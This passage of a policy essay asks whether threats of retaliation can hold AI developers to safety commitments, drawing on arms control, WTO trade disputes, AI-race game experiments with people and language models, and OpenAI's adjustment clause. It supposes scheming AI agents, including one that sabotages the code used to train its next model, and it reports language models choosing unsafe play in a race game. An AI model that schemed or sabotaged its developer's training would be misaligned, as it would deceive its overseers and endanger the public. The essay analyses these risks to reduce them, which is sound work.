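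Before the expiry, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Aster and Birch used the same kind of conditional commitment. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant found no dialogue. According to Russia's envoy in Geneva, speaking in July, the United States was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to load stored warheads onto its missiles and refit some bombers for nuclear weapons. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*,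 reports that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday". In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but nothing has replaced the old limits.

Neither country now needs a breach to justify building up its arsenal. The sanction Schelling described restrains both, and it may work better here than it did for the INF Treaty. Both have stored warheads they can load onto existing missiles, so either could match the other's build-up sooner than it could develop a new weapon.

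### Answering a nuclear test

Rearming can harm the country that does it. Schelling noted that both sides in an arms race may spend money on weapons that largely cancel each other out. He worried more about weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, because they make war more likely even when both sides have them. A state that answered a breach with such weapons would endanger itself, as Aster would by going back to the old training method. But a state can respond instead with weapons such as submarine-based missiles, which can survive an attack and do not have to be fired in a hurry.

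Nuclear testing is a harder case. As Schelling would have predicted, the pause he wrote about ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. But if Russia or China openly tested a weapon today, many specialists would advise the United States not to follow, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Hecker has argued that the United States has more to lose than to gain from renewed testing.

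A US nuclear test made in answer to a Russian one might mostly help China, because the United States has already learned more from testing. It carried out more than 1,000 tests before it stopped in 1992, while China carried out 45. American laboratories have since spent decades building computer models and non-nuclear experiments that draw on those results, and they use them to assess the existing warheads every year. A new American test would add fairly little to that knowledge. It would also make testing politically easier for other countries, and those with less data would learn more from each explosion. China could use a series of tests to develop smaller or more advanced warheads.

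Supporters of testing reply that restraint is worth little if rivals are not restrained. The US government has accused Russia for years of secret nuclear tests with very small yields. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons physically, not only in computer models, to ensure they are safe and reliable. Allies who depend on American protection might also see a failure to respond as weakness. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary soon said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

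The reply is strongest if China has begun a full series of tests. American restraint would then no longer deny China much knowledge, so the main drawback of responding would be gone. After a single Russian test, that drawback would remain, and the United States could answer with sanctions or conventional weapons instead. Even between nuclear powers, then, the threat to respond in kind is doubtful in some of the cases where a state would most naturally make it.

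This harm comes from what other countries do next, unlike the harm to Aster, which comes from its own models. Weapons designers learn something about their own weapons from the test itself.

### What treaty law allows

International law generally accepts that a state may stop performing a treaty that another party has broken. The main rule, Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, allows one party to a two-party treaty to suspend or end it if the other commits a material breach. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its purpose. The United States cited Russia's material breach when it suspended the INF Treaty, and then withdrew under the treaty's own exit clause.

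The rules are stricter when a treaty has many parties. The other parties can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. A party especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. A party can suspend its own performance more generally only if the breach radically changes the position of every party. Disarmament treaties are the standard example of this last case, because a country cannot rearm against one member and stay disarmed towards the rest. Similarly, if one of twelve AI developers cheated, another could not abandon careful training towards that rival and keep it towards the other ten.

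The United States' countermeasures under New START rest on a related rule, which lets an injured state temporarily stop performing an obligation in order to bring the violator back into compliance, if its response is proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Withholding data fits this rule well. A developer that dropped an anti-scheming practice could retrain its model later, but it could not undo what a scheming model had done in the meantime.

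Article 60 also bars a state from responding to another's breach by suspending provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character, above all those that forbid reprisals against them. If one army tortures its prisoners of war and the other starts doing the same, the second army harms people who had no part in the breach, and it does not make its own captured soldiers any safer, except perhaps by frightening the enemy into stopping. Each side accepts ordinary treaty obligations in exchange for the other's performance, so a party that no longer gets that performance can stop performing too, but states owe humane treatment to the prisoners themselves, whatever the other government does.

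An anti-scheming practice shares features of both. Aster adopted it partly in exchange for Birch's restraint, so Birch has little ground to complain if Aster drops it after Birch breaks its promise. But the practice also protects Aster's customers and the wider public, who have broken no promise.

Threats to retaliate against the innocent have sometimes worked. No army used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, although the main powers had it. Schelling wrote in 1966 that only the threat of using gas in return could enforce any understanding about it, in a passage that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces. Governments that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, concluded in the 1990s, have since given up that threat. They may never use chemical weapons, even against a state that has used them first.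 Instead, as Roberts describes, they agreed to help the victims of a chemical attack and stopped selling certain chemicals to countries outside the convention.

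## Trade retaliation, where the punisher also pays

Trade disputes are a closer test of a threat that hurts whoever carries it out. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to limit their tariffs and not to discriminate against each other's goods. When a member breaks a promise, the injured country may raise tariffs in return, but its own shoppers and manufacturers then pay more for imports. Governments have threatened such tariffs for decades, and some threats have worked.

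### From a ruling to a tariff

Before it can retaliate, an injured country must hold talks with the offender and then win its case before a panel, whose ruling the loser may appeal. The offender then has a "reasonable period" to change its policy, in practice three to fifteen months. If it does not, the two sides have twenty days to agree on compensation. If they fail to agree, the injured country can ask to "suspend concessions", which usually means putting high tariffs on some of the offender's exports. If the offender disputes the amount, arbitrators set a limit, normally equal to the export revenue the injured country is losing. The WTO's members then authorise the retaliation unless all of them object, including the country that asked for it. The retaliation must end when the offender complies.

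Suppose a Canadian shop imports an American mattress for $400 and Canada adds a 100% tariff. The shop now pays $800, or a little less if the American maker cuts its price to keep the customer. The shop could instead buy a Canadian mattress, whose maker can now charge more. The Canadian maker and the Canadian treasury gain, but economists generally expect buyers to lose more than those two gain. The main exception is a country that buys so much that foreign sellers have to absorb much of the tariff.

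*The Credibility Imperative* (Nzelibe, 2005) points out that an injured country's threat to retaliate may lack credibility, because retaliating makes that country poorer. In standard economic theory, a government that cared only about its country's total welfare would choose free trade whatever other governments did. Its threat would not be credible, like Aster's at s = 8. But real governments listen more to producers than to shoppers, because producers lobby and most shoppers do not. They treat opening their own market as a concession made in return for access to other markets, and they may be willing to impose a tariff that costs their country money.

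### Ecuador and Antigua

In the 1990s the European Union's import rules for bananas favoured growers in former European colonies. The United States and Ecuador won cases against the rules. According to the European Commission, the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate by $191.4 million in April 1999 and Ecuador by $201.6 million in May 2000. The United States imposed tariffs. Ecuador never retaliated, although it also had permission to suspend obligations in a different field from the one where the breach occurred, which is called cross-retaliation. For example, it could have stopped protecting some European intellectual property.

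Ecuador's government defended its decision not to retaliate in *Contribution of Ecuador to the Improvement of the Dispute Settlement Understanding of the WTO* (2002). It argued that retaliation becomes a "boomerang" because it harms domestic traders uninvolved in the dispute. It also doubted that retaliation worked, since the EU had "easily withstood" 27 months of it. Ecuador settled on 30 April 2001, nineteen days after the United States. Kenety's *Ecuador withdraws challenge to EU-US banana deal* (2001) says it received slight technical changes in return. Ecuador may have benefited from the American tariffs without imposing any itself. The dispute continued after the settlement, and the US Trade Representative's *Regime for the Importation, Sale and Distribution of Bananas* lists new compliance panels in 2007 and 2008.

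Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 that the United States was prosecuting foreign online gambling companies despite having promised to open its market to them. Antigua won, and *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009) reports that the WTO awarded it the right to suspend $21 million a year in American intellectual property rights. Infojustice reports that Antigua received formal authorisation in January 2013. Cross-retaliation, which targets a different area of trade from the one in dispute, suited Antigua because it had little other trade with the United States that it could restrict without harming itself. Letting local firms copy American films or software would, if anything, have lowered prices at home.

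Even so, Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) found that Antigua had still not used the right and had again stopped short of directly threatening to do so. Palmedo reports that the United States had neither paid compensation nor changed its law, while Antigua put its total losses at more than $250 million, about a quarter of its annual output. The Jamaica Observer reported in January 2025 that hope of a settlement was beginning to fade.

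### Cotton subsidies and meat labels

Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies, and in 2009 arbitrators capped its retaliation at an amount that would rise and fall with the subsidies. Brazil expected the cap for the year to be about $800 million, while the United States expected about $300 million, according to Stabroek News' *WTO allows Brazil sanctions in US cotton row* (2009). Brazil could cross-retaliate only if the total exceeded a threshold that varied from year to year.

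Brazil then made its threat specific. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program* (2010), Brazil announced retaliation of up to $829.3 million, including $268.3 million outside trade in goods. In March 2010 it published a list of 102 American goods that would face tariffs of up to 100% from 6 April, followed by a preliminary list of patents and other intellectual property rights it might restrict.

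The deadline led to intense negotiations, and Brazil suspended its plans to retaliate. The United States agreed to pay $12.25 million a month to a Brazilian cotton institute, according to IATP, an American farm-policy institute. In 2014 it made a final payment of $300 million and accepted new rules for its export credit guarantees. According to the Hagstrom Report's *History of the Brazil-U.S. cotton case*, Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and accepted limits on new challenges to American cotton support. Brazil obtained money and some reform, but not an end to the subsidies. Nzelibe had warned that compensation has this weakness because it moves the cost of a breach from well-organised exporters to a large, scattered group that hardly notices it, in this case American taxpayers.

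The dispute over meat labels ended with the United States complying in full. American shops had to label beef and pork with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered, which made it more expensive for meatpackers to handle Canadian and Mexican animals alongside American ones. Canada and Mexico won their case, and in 2013 the United States responded with stricter labels. Canada then published a list of American goods on which it might impose a 100% surtax, including mattresses, wooden furniture, maple syrup and ketchup, according to JD Supra.

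On 7 December 2015 arbitrators limited retaliation by Canada and Mexico to a combined total of about $1 billion a year. Bown and Brewster (2017), in *US–COOL Retaliation*, consider this implausibly large. The United States had estimated the damage at less than $100 million, and the two complainants had asked for roughly three times the award. Congress repealed the labelling rules for beef and pork on 18 December. The WTO formally authorised retaliation on 21 December, and neither Canada nor Mexico imposed a tariff.

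The Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling* presents the repeal as a response to the arbitrators' decision. The timing strongly supports this, but the labels' powerful domestic opponents were already winning the argument, so Canada and Mexico only had to add to the pressure. American meat companies had sued to stop the labels, more than a hundred business organisations had joined a coalition against them, and the House of Representatives had voted for repeal in June.

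### Why some threats were more believable

Economic size is part of the explanation. Losing $21 million a year is trivial for the United States, while $1 billion of threatened tariffs worries many exporters. Retaliation also costs a large economy less, because it has more imports to choose from and may be able to push some of the cost onto foreign sellers. But size did not win the United States a quick victory in the banana dispute. Its award was slightly smaller than Ecuador's, and although it did impose the tariffs, the EU held out for more than two years.

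The choice of targets helped in both of the successful cases. Canada makes its own maple syrup and furniture, so its shoppers would have had domestic substitutes. It also published its list for public comment, which let Canadian firms that depended on a product object. Choosing the right targets can also increase the pressure on the offender. American mattress makers had no stake in how shops labelled beef, but a Canadian surtax would have given them a reason to lobby against the labels. Nzelibe regards this effect on exporters as the main strength of trade retaliation.

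Cross-retaliation, such as suspending foreign patents or copyrights, can remove most of the cost to consumers, but Ecuador and Antigua both had the right to use it and did not. Suspending these protections may discourage investors, and a small country may have few firms able to copy the protected goods. Brazil, with its larger economy, could threaten both to suspend patents and to impose tariffs on a long list of goods. Cross-retaliation seems to have made a strong threat cheaper to carry out, but it did not make a weak threat effective.

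The last way to make a threat credible is to have a domestic group that wants the tariff anyway. A Canadian furniture maker gains from a surtax on American furniture, so it will press its government to carry out the threat. Nzelibe draws the odd conclusion that a country with strong protectionist lobbies may be better at defending free trade, because others believe its threats. A country without such lobbies can bluff while others are unsure what retaliation would cost it, but they will see through the bluff if it leaves a long breach unpunished. Antigua's threat has had this problem for years.

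### How often retaliation is needed, and the broken appeal system

Most disputes never get as far as these four. *WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025) reports that the vast majority of WTO rulings lead to compliance. Bown and Brewster count the meat case as only the twelfth dispute, out of several hundred filed, to produce an arbitrators' report on retaliation. Countries that win the right to retaliate do not always use it. Arbitrators had set retaliation limits five times by the end of 2000, but by Ecuador's count in mid-2002, complainants had suspended concessions only twice.

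The threat of retaliation shouldn't get credit for all this compliance. Governments may comply because they expect to need the system themselves, or because they never cared much about the policy they lost over. Few disputes reach retaliation, and in 2002 Ecuador noted that all of those had ended in late compliance or none. This doesn't prove the threat useless, because those disputes involve only the offenders it failed to deter. Taylor, a law professor, found that losing governments have used gaps in the rules to delay compliance for long periods, and sometimes permanently.

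Since December 2019, governments have had a much simpler way to delay. The United States has blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, leaving it unable to hear cases. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and because the ruling cannot take effect during an appeal, the winner never reaches the stage of authorised retaliation. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes how the United States did this after a panel ruled in January 2026 that some of its clean-energy tax credits broke WTO rules. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), a group of 132 members proposed for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026 to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused.

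Developers could also require an independent ruling before anyone retaliates. This would reduce the risk that a developer drops a practice over a false suspicion, but a cheat could drag out the procedure. Canada and Mexico waited about seven years from the first complaint to the arbitrators' award, whereas two developers at s = 2 could wait no more than four quarters.

### What a developer could copy

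Aster could choose its targets as Canada did, by suspending only the least protective part of the practice. For example, it might keep using MONA for agents that write its own training code but return to ordinary training for agents that handle customers' refunds. Suppose, as before, that s is 8 for Aster and 2 for Birch. Suppose also that the suspended part accounts for half of the practice's cost and competitive loss but only a quarter of its safety gain. Aster would gain 3.5 and lose 2 by suspending it, so the threat is credible. But Birch would still get 5.25 in each round by breaking its promise, more than the 3 it gets by keeping it, so the threat does not deter Birch.

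A partial suspension could work if the most expensive part of the practice added relatively little safety. If the suspended part accounted for 90% of the cost and competitive loss but only half of the safety gain, Birch would get 2.8 in each round after the first. This is just under 3, so only an extremely patient Birch would be deterred. Aster would also have to know which part protects it least. Canada could look up who makes mattresses, but Aster cannot easily measure how much each part of its training reduces scheming.

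Retaliation in another field looks more promising. If Aster rents computing capacity or licenses software to Birch, it could stop without making its own models less safe. To be deterred, Birch would have to lose more than the 5 per round it gains by cheating. Rivals that do little business with each other may have nothing that valuable to withhold, much as Antigua had little trade to restrict. Withholding safety research would be a poor choice because it might make Birch's models riskier for everyone, including Aster.

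A developer's sales and product teams can act like a protectionist lobby. Aster's teams would benefit from a faster, cheaper agent, so Birch might well believe that they would insist on retaliation. But they would push Aster to drop the safety practice even if Birch complied, and they would resist bringing it back afterwards. Giving these teams more influence to make the threat believable would therefore make Aster more likely to cheat.

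None of these devices makes dropping an anti-scheming practice as safe as raising a tariff. The arbitrators' limit also roughly caps the cost to the retaliating country, and most of that cost ends when the country lifts the tariff. If Aster trains a scheming model while punishing Birch, nobody can cap the harm in advance, and it could continue after Birch gives in. For instance, the model might have sabotaged the code that Aster uses to train its next model.

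## A race game played by simulated populations, people and language models

Unlike missiles or tariffs, AI development may involve a prize for finishing first. Such a prize changes both the downsides of retaliation and what it can achieve. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes this prize central to its model of a race between AI developers.

Two developers race to finish a fixed amount of work, and in each round each chooses Safe or Unsafe. Safe costs money, while Unsafe is free and moves the developer *s* times as fast (*s* is a speed here, not the own-risk benefit). In each round the two share the income from their current products in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that always plays Unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that destroys everything it has earned, and one that plays Unsafe half the time has half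 that probability.

Each of the model's 100 simulated developers follows a fixed strategy and does not plan ahead. Developers tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own. The researchers calculate which strategies the population uses most of the time.

In a short race, the prize is so large that income along the way hardly matters. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe developers also expect half each, but they get it *s* times sooner and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Since the model counts earnings per round, both do better by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or equivalently if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

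Safe play spreads only when the risk of a setback is higher. Suppose half the population is safe and half unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. It again gets the prize sooner but risks a setback. Safe play earns more only if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*).

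If Unsafe is one and a half times as fast as Safe, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range above 0.78 the compliance zone, where safe play is better for the developers as a group and also spreads. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe play is better for the group and spreads. In the dilemma zone between them, the developers would earn more if all were safe, but the population becomes unsafe anyway. A 30% chance of ruin can be worth taking in this model because only the racers' earnings are counted.

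More racers make the dilemma worse, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 0.94. By the same formula, it would be about 0.98 for the twelve companies that METR counted.

### Answering Unsafe with Unsafe

Han and colleagues also included a tit-for-tat strategy, which plays Safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. Adding it does not change either threshold in the short race, although tit-for-tat protects cooperation well in many repeated games.

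Retaliation comes too late to stop an unsafe developer from winning the prize. The developer gets ahead in the first round, and its rival then switches to Unsafe. From there the two move at the same speed, so the first developer still wins, as it would have against a rival that stayed safe. Retaliation reduces only its income along the way, which is trivial compared with the prize. For the same reason, taking away a detected violator's income in every later round as well does not change the result.

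In a long race, the income along the way is what matters, and tit-for-tat can help. With the values Han and colleagues use, a safe developer facing an unsafe rival earns 0.6 a round while the rival earns 2.4. If the safe developer becomes unsafe too, each earns 2. If nobody ever detects unsafe conduct, developers that are always safe can displace unsafe ones only when *p* is above 0.64, while tit-for-tat developers can do so when *p* is above 0.25.

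That second figure makes retaliation look better than it should, because the payoff table leaves out the risk from the tit-for-tat developer's own unsafe rounds. If that developer ran the same risk as the rival it copies, 0.25 would become 0.5. Tit-for-tat would still do better than unconditional safety, but by much less.

Detection removes the advantage of playing Unsafe. In this model, a developer caught playing Unsafe earns nothing that round because nobody uses its product. If each unsafe developer has a 50% chance of being caught, staying safe against an unsafe rival earns 1.8 a round, while copying the rival earns 1.5. Aster may be in this position if its customers care about safety, because those who would leave Birch over its training method would also leave Aster for adopting it.

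### Slowing the violator down

Tit-for-tat did not help in the short race, so the same group looked for a punishment that would. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues gave some developers a strategy that always plays Safe but responds to a rival's Unsafe round by slowing that rival down, which also slows the punisher somewhat. A company might do this by reporting a rival's misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it.

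With *s* = 1.5 again, a race of 100 steps, and a punishment that reduces both speeds by 1, the punisher stops completely and the rival moves at a third of its former speed. The rival still wins, but it needs about three times as many rounds, so the prize is worth less per round. The level of risk at which this kind of safe developer can displace unsafe ones falls from 0.78 to about 0.60. If the punishment reduces both speeds by 1.5 or more, nobody finishes, and the threshold falls to 0.33, which closes the dilemma zone. A punishment that slows the punisher as much as the rival can therefore still work, provided that it takes away the prize.

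Aster would lose time by using this punishment, but its own agents would stay as safe as before. In the model, however, a punishment that takes little from the punisher and strongly affects its target also suppresses unsafe development in the innovation zone, where such development would benefit the racers as a group.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* deals with this by letting developers choose whether to pledge to play Safe. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, and only those who pledge and then play Unsafe are penalised. Developers that refuse to pledge can play either way without penalty, but those willing to pledge play Unsafe against them, much as in a conditional commitment. At low risk, openly unsafe developers dominate. At intermediate risk, the population consists mostly of developers that pledge, keep their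 pledge and punish those who break it. At high risk, most developers are safe without any pledge.

The threat to play Unsafe against refusers may not contribute much to safety, since the safety results were similar when the researchers had willing pledgers stay safe even against refusers. The penalty for broken pledges matters more. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers that broke their pledges survived. Penalties from an outside institution worked about as well as those from the other racer.

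None of this tests whether the threat is credible. A simulated punisher loses nothing by being ready to punish as long as it meets only safe developers. It also follows its strategy automatically, so it cannot decide after a breach that slowing itself down is a bad idea.

### People in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings, risk and position.

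In each round, a player who chose Safe moved one step forward, and a player who chose Unsafe moved one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

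Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group that had played Unsafe in half the rounds would therefore have a 30% chance of losing its earnings.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90% to play Safe more often than people facing 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. The 60% and 90% groups each chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and people's choices between gambles did not predict how they played. The researchers later added a 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

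They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. This is consistent with retaliation, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the researchers looked for the pattern only after their predictions had failed. The type of regression they had planned gives a smaller effect that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). They also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

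The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is even weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in some analyses. In the full regressions, this held only for players who had just played Safe against a safe rival, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions.

### What retaliation was worth to the players

The payoffs show what a self-interested player should have done. Suppose each player stays safe or unsafe for the whole race, and the race lasts the expected nine rounds. Two safe players each get half the prize, which is 50, plus 9 units along the way, for a total of 59. Two unsafe players each get (50 + 18)(1 − *p*) = 68(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the maximum risk. A safe player facing an unsafe one gets no prize and only 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 units, while the unsafe player gets 121.6(1 − *p*). The paper's supplement gives the same totals.

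| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

Playing Unsafe against a safe rival is the better choice only when the maximum risk is below roughly 51%, but against an unsafe rival it remains better until the risk reaches 92%. Between these two figures, the game is a stag hunt, in which no player gains by being the first to play Unsafe but each gains by matching a rival that does. Both the 60% and the 90% groups fell in this range.

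In the last row of the table, where the maximum risk is 90%, a player that matches an unsafe rival will probably lose everything, yet its expected winnings are still higher than if it stayed safe (6.8 instead of 5.4). Caution protects a player's winnings, but a player that is certain to lose the race has hardly any to protect, so it may as well gamble on a small chance of half the prize. A threat that looks self-destructive can therefore be credible if coming second is almost as bad as a disaster.

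In the two-developer model, Aster benefited equally from safer agents whether it was ahead of Birch or behind. The race game suggests that this benefit could shrink as Aster falls behind. If losing the race would bankrupt Aster, its owners might care much less about a danger to a company they are about to lose. Birch would then have reason to take Aster's threat seriously, even if Aster worries a great deal about scheming. But if Aster can stay profitable in second place, it still has a company to protect, and its threat is as doubtful as before.

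The table assumes that the retaliator plays Unsafe from the start. A player that switches to Unsafe only after seeing a breach is already half a step behind, and it never catches up with a rival that keeps playing Unsafe. It loses the race, so it cannot suffer the setback. It expects 0.6 from the first round and 2 from each of the other eight, for a total of 16.6, compared with 5.4 if it stayed safe. Its threat to retaliate is therefore credible at any level of risk.

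Retaliation also does little harm to the rival that broke first, which now expects 118.4(1 − *p*) instead of 121.6(1 − *p*), a loss of less than 3%. As in the short race of the simulated developers, retaliation doesn't change who gets the prize.

Retaliation works much better against a brief breach. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player that chooses Unsafe only in the first round wins by half a step if the other never responds. Its setback risk is just 10%, and its expected payoff is about 99, far more than the 59 for mutual safety. The 51% threshold therefore applies only to players that must stick to one course. If the other player answers with a single Unsafe round, they tie and each expects 54, which leaves the cheat worse off than if it had played Safe throughout. The retaliator also gains, because it would have expected only 8.6 if it hadn't responded.

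A threat's strength depends on whether the retaliator can still catch up. It also depends on timing, since from the fifth round onwards there is a one in five chance that the race ends before the other player can respond. Fernández Domingos and Han compare four simple strategies in their supplement. Unconditional safety is never stable, because a rival can beat it by cheating once. Tit-for-tat is stable at a maximum risk of 90% but not at 60% or 10%.

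This limits what the participants' behaviour can show about Aster. At every level of risk, players benefited from answering an unsafe rival, so the results can't show whether people would retaliate at their own expense. Changing the rules so that a setback could strike losers too could test this. At 90% risk, a player who answered a persistently unsafe rival would then play Unsafe in eight rounds out of nine, run an 80% risk of a setback, and expect a payoff of about 3.3, compared with 5.4 for staying safe. That version would be closer to Aster's position, since a scheming agent endangers the company that runs it whether or not that company leads the market.

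### Language models as players

If AI agents make such decisions for companies, or help people make them, their habits in these games will matter. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race and compared them with the human participants.

The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano did so 54% of the time, close to the 56% for people, while three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%. Individual people differed from one another far more than most models differed between runs.

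GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its rival's last move was much less useful for predicting what it would do next. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move from five facts about the race, then measured how much each fact contributed. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the total for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. A developer could not count on GPT-5.4-nano to retaliate against a breach, or on the threat of retaliation to restrain it.

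Claude Opus 5 probably wasn't a retaliator, although at 43% it looked like one too. It almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Because its opponent was another copy of the same model, the two made the same moves, so the rival's last move only indicated which risk group they were in. Real companies could also be mistaken for retaliators if they drop a practice at the same time because they have read the same evidence.

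It is also unclear how well the players understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and now old. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger and newer models may do much better.

The wording of the instructions affected play more than anything people revealed about themselves. Telling a model that its company's executive was risk-seeking instead of cautious raised its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Whoever writes the instructions for such an agent may largely decide whether it retaliates. A company that wanted rivals to believe its threat would have to show them the instructions and convince them that it would not change the instructions after a breach.

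### From players to companies

A player who risks a £2 prize against a stranger has little in common with a company that has investors, lawyers and a safety team. The game's rules differ from real AI development in more serious ways.

The participants had made no agreement, so a rival that played Unsafe broke no promise. A player that followed may have wanted to punish the rival, to keep up, or to earn more. In terms of the Aster and Birch example, the experiment is at least as close to a release clause as to retaliation in kind. It gives Birch some reason to doubt that Aster would stay careful alone, since people readily followed an unsafe rival even when the stated risk was very high. But Birch should expect the same response whether or not Aster had made a threat.

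Participants also knew the exact odds of a setback, while developers have to guess how likely scheming is. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how cautiously participants played, even though they could see the number on their screens. They may have paid more attention to their rival than to the risk.

The setback harmed only the player that suffered it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives three separate reasons why firms race: they discount the future, part of the danger falls on others, and they are competing for a prize. The experiment leaves out the danger to others, and discounting can have little effect in a twenty-minute session. Han and colleagues tested a shared setback in their simulations, and it left the thresholds for a short race unchanged. A safe developer that loses to an unsafe one has already lost the prize,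 so it has little more to lose in the disaster. That reasoning applies to a company's profits, but not to the lives of its staff or anyone else.

Much then depends on which race the companies think they are in. A developer is in the short race if it expects the first company to reach some level of AI to take nearly everything. It may well follow a rival that cheats, but it cannot deter that rival by promising to do so. A developer that expects to sell models for decades is in the long race, where retaliation can hurt the cheat more. But this developer also has a business to protect from its own models, which makes it less willing to retaliate. The same company may contain people of both opinions, and Birch would have to guess which of them will decide.

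Finally, every participant saw the rival's choice on the next screen, whereas Aster needed an outside evaluator to discover Birch's breach.

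## What OpenAI and Anthropic say they will do if a rival is less careful

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for what they may do if a rival takes fewer precautions. These rules are not part of an agreement, so no rival can breach them as Birch breached its deal with Aster. Still, the rules are the best available evidence of how a real developer expects to behave in Aster's position.

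### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three of them: cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and help with biological and chemical weapons. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

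If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

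OpenAI reasons that a careless release by a rival raises the risk everyone faces and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This makes sense for misuse. If a rival's model will explain to anyone how to make a nerve agent, OpenAI's refusal prevents little, because a would-be poisoner can use the other model. OpenAI could then relax its refusals without adding much to the danger.

It makes much less sense for scheming. A scheming agent at Birch does not make a scheming agent at Aster harmless, since each could do its own damage. With the failure rates used earlier, Aster's caution lowered the risk by 9.5 percentage points when Birch was careful and by 8.5 when Birch was careless. A developer that dropped an anti-scheming practice in response to a rival would therefore find it hard to meet OpenAI's third condition, unless its rivals were already so reckless that its own models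 would add little to the risk.

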